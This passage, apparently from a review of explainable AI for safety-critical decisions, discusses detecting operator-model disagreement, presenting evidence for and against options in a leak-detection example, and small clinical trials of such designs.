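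Recording the operator's first decision also lets the software detect when the operator and the model disagree. Cartocci and colleagues describe earlier work with air traffic controllers in which explanations were most valuable when the advice conflicted with the controller's own judgement, or when the controller had to document a decision. When the advice matched the controller's judgement, an explanation was often unnecessary and could add to the workload. A display could therefore stay simple until the operator and the model disagree. But if both were wrong in the same way, the operator would get no prompt to check.

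A more radical change is to stop giving a single recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that systems show evidence for and against each option and leave the person to weigh it. In the leak plant, the screen might compare a leak with a faulty sensor. The pressure drop and temperature rise would support a leak, while equal flow at both ends of the pipe would count against it. Sensor B's agreement with sensor A would not count as independent evidence, because B only copies A.

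Ordinary attributions can supply only part of such a list. Negative bars show which readings lowered the score, but the flow meters are not inputs to the leak network, so they would never appear among the bars. Someone who knows the plant has to decide which options are realistic and what evidence would distinguish them.

Small trials of related designs have had encouraging results. In *From oracular to judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians saw explanations for and against a diagnosis. They were more accurate than when they saw a single prediction, and their trust better matched the quality of the advice. In *Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024), 16 readers saw similar past cases instead of highlighted parts of the image, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Specialists improved most, and the researchers found no sign of complacency.

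Of the six studies that tested safety directly, only these two reported an improvement. Both designs require people to compare alternatives, which may be why they work, but comparing takes more effort than looking at a highlighted area. A doctor who has several minutes for a scan can make that effort more easily than a controller with two aircraft on conflicting courses. The trials were also too small to show how the designs would perform over months of routine use, when operators may stop reading the evidence against the option they already prefer.
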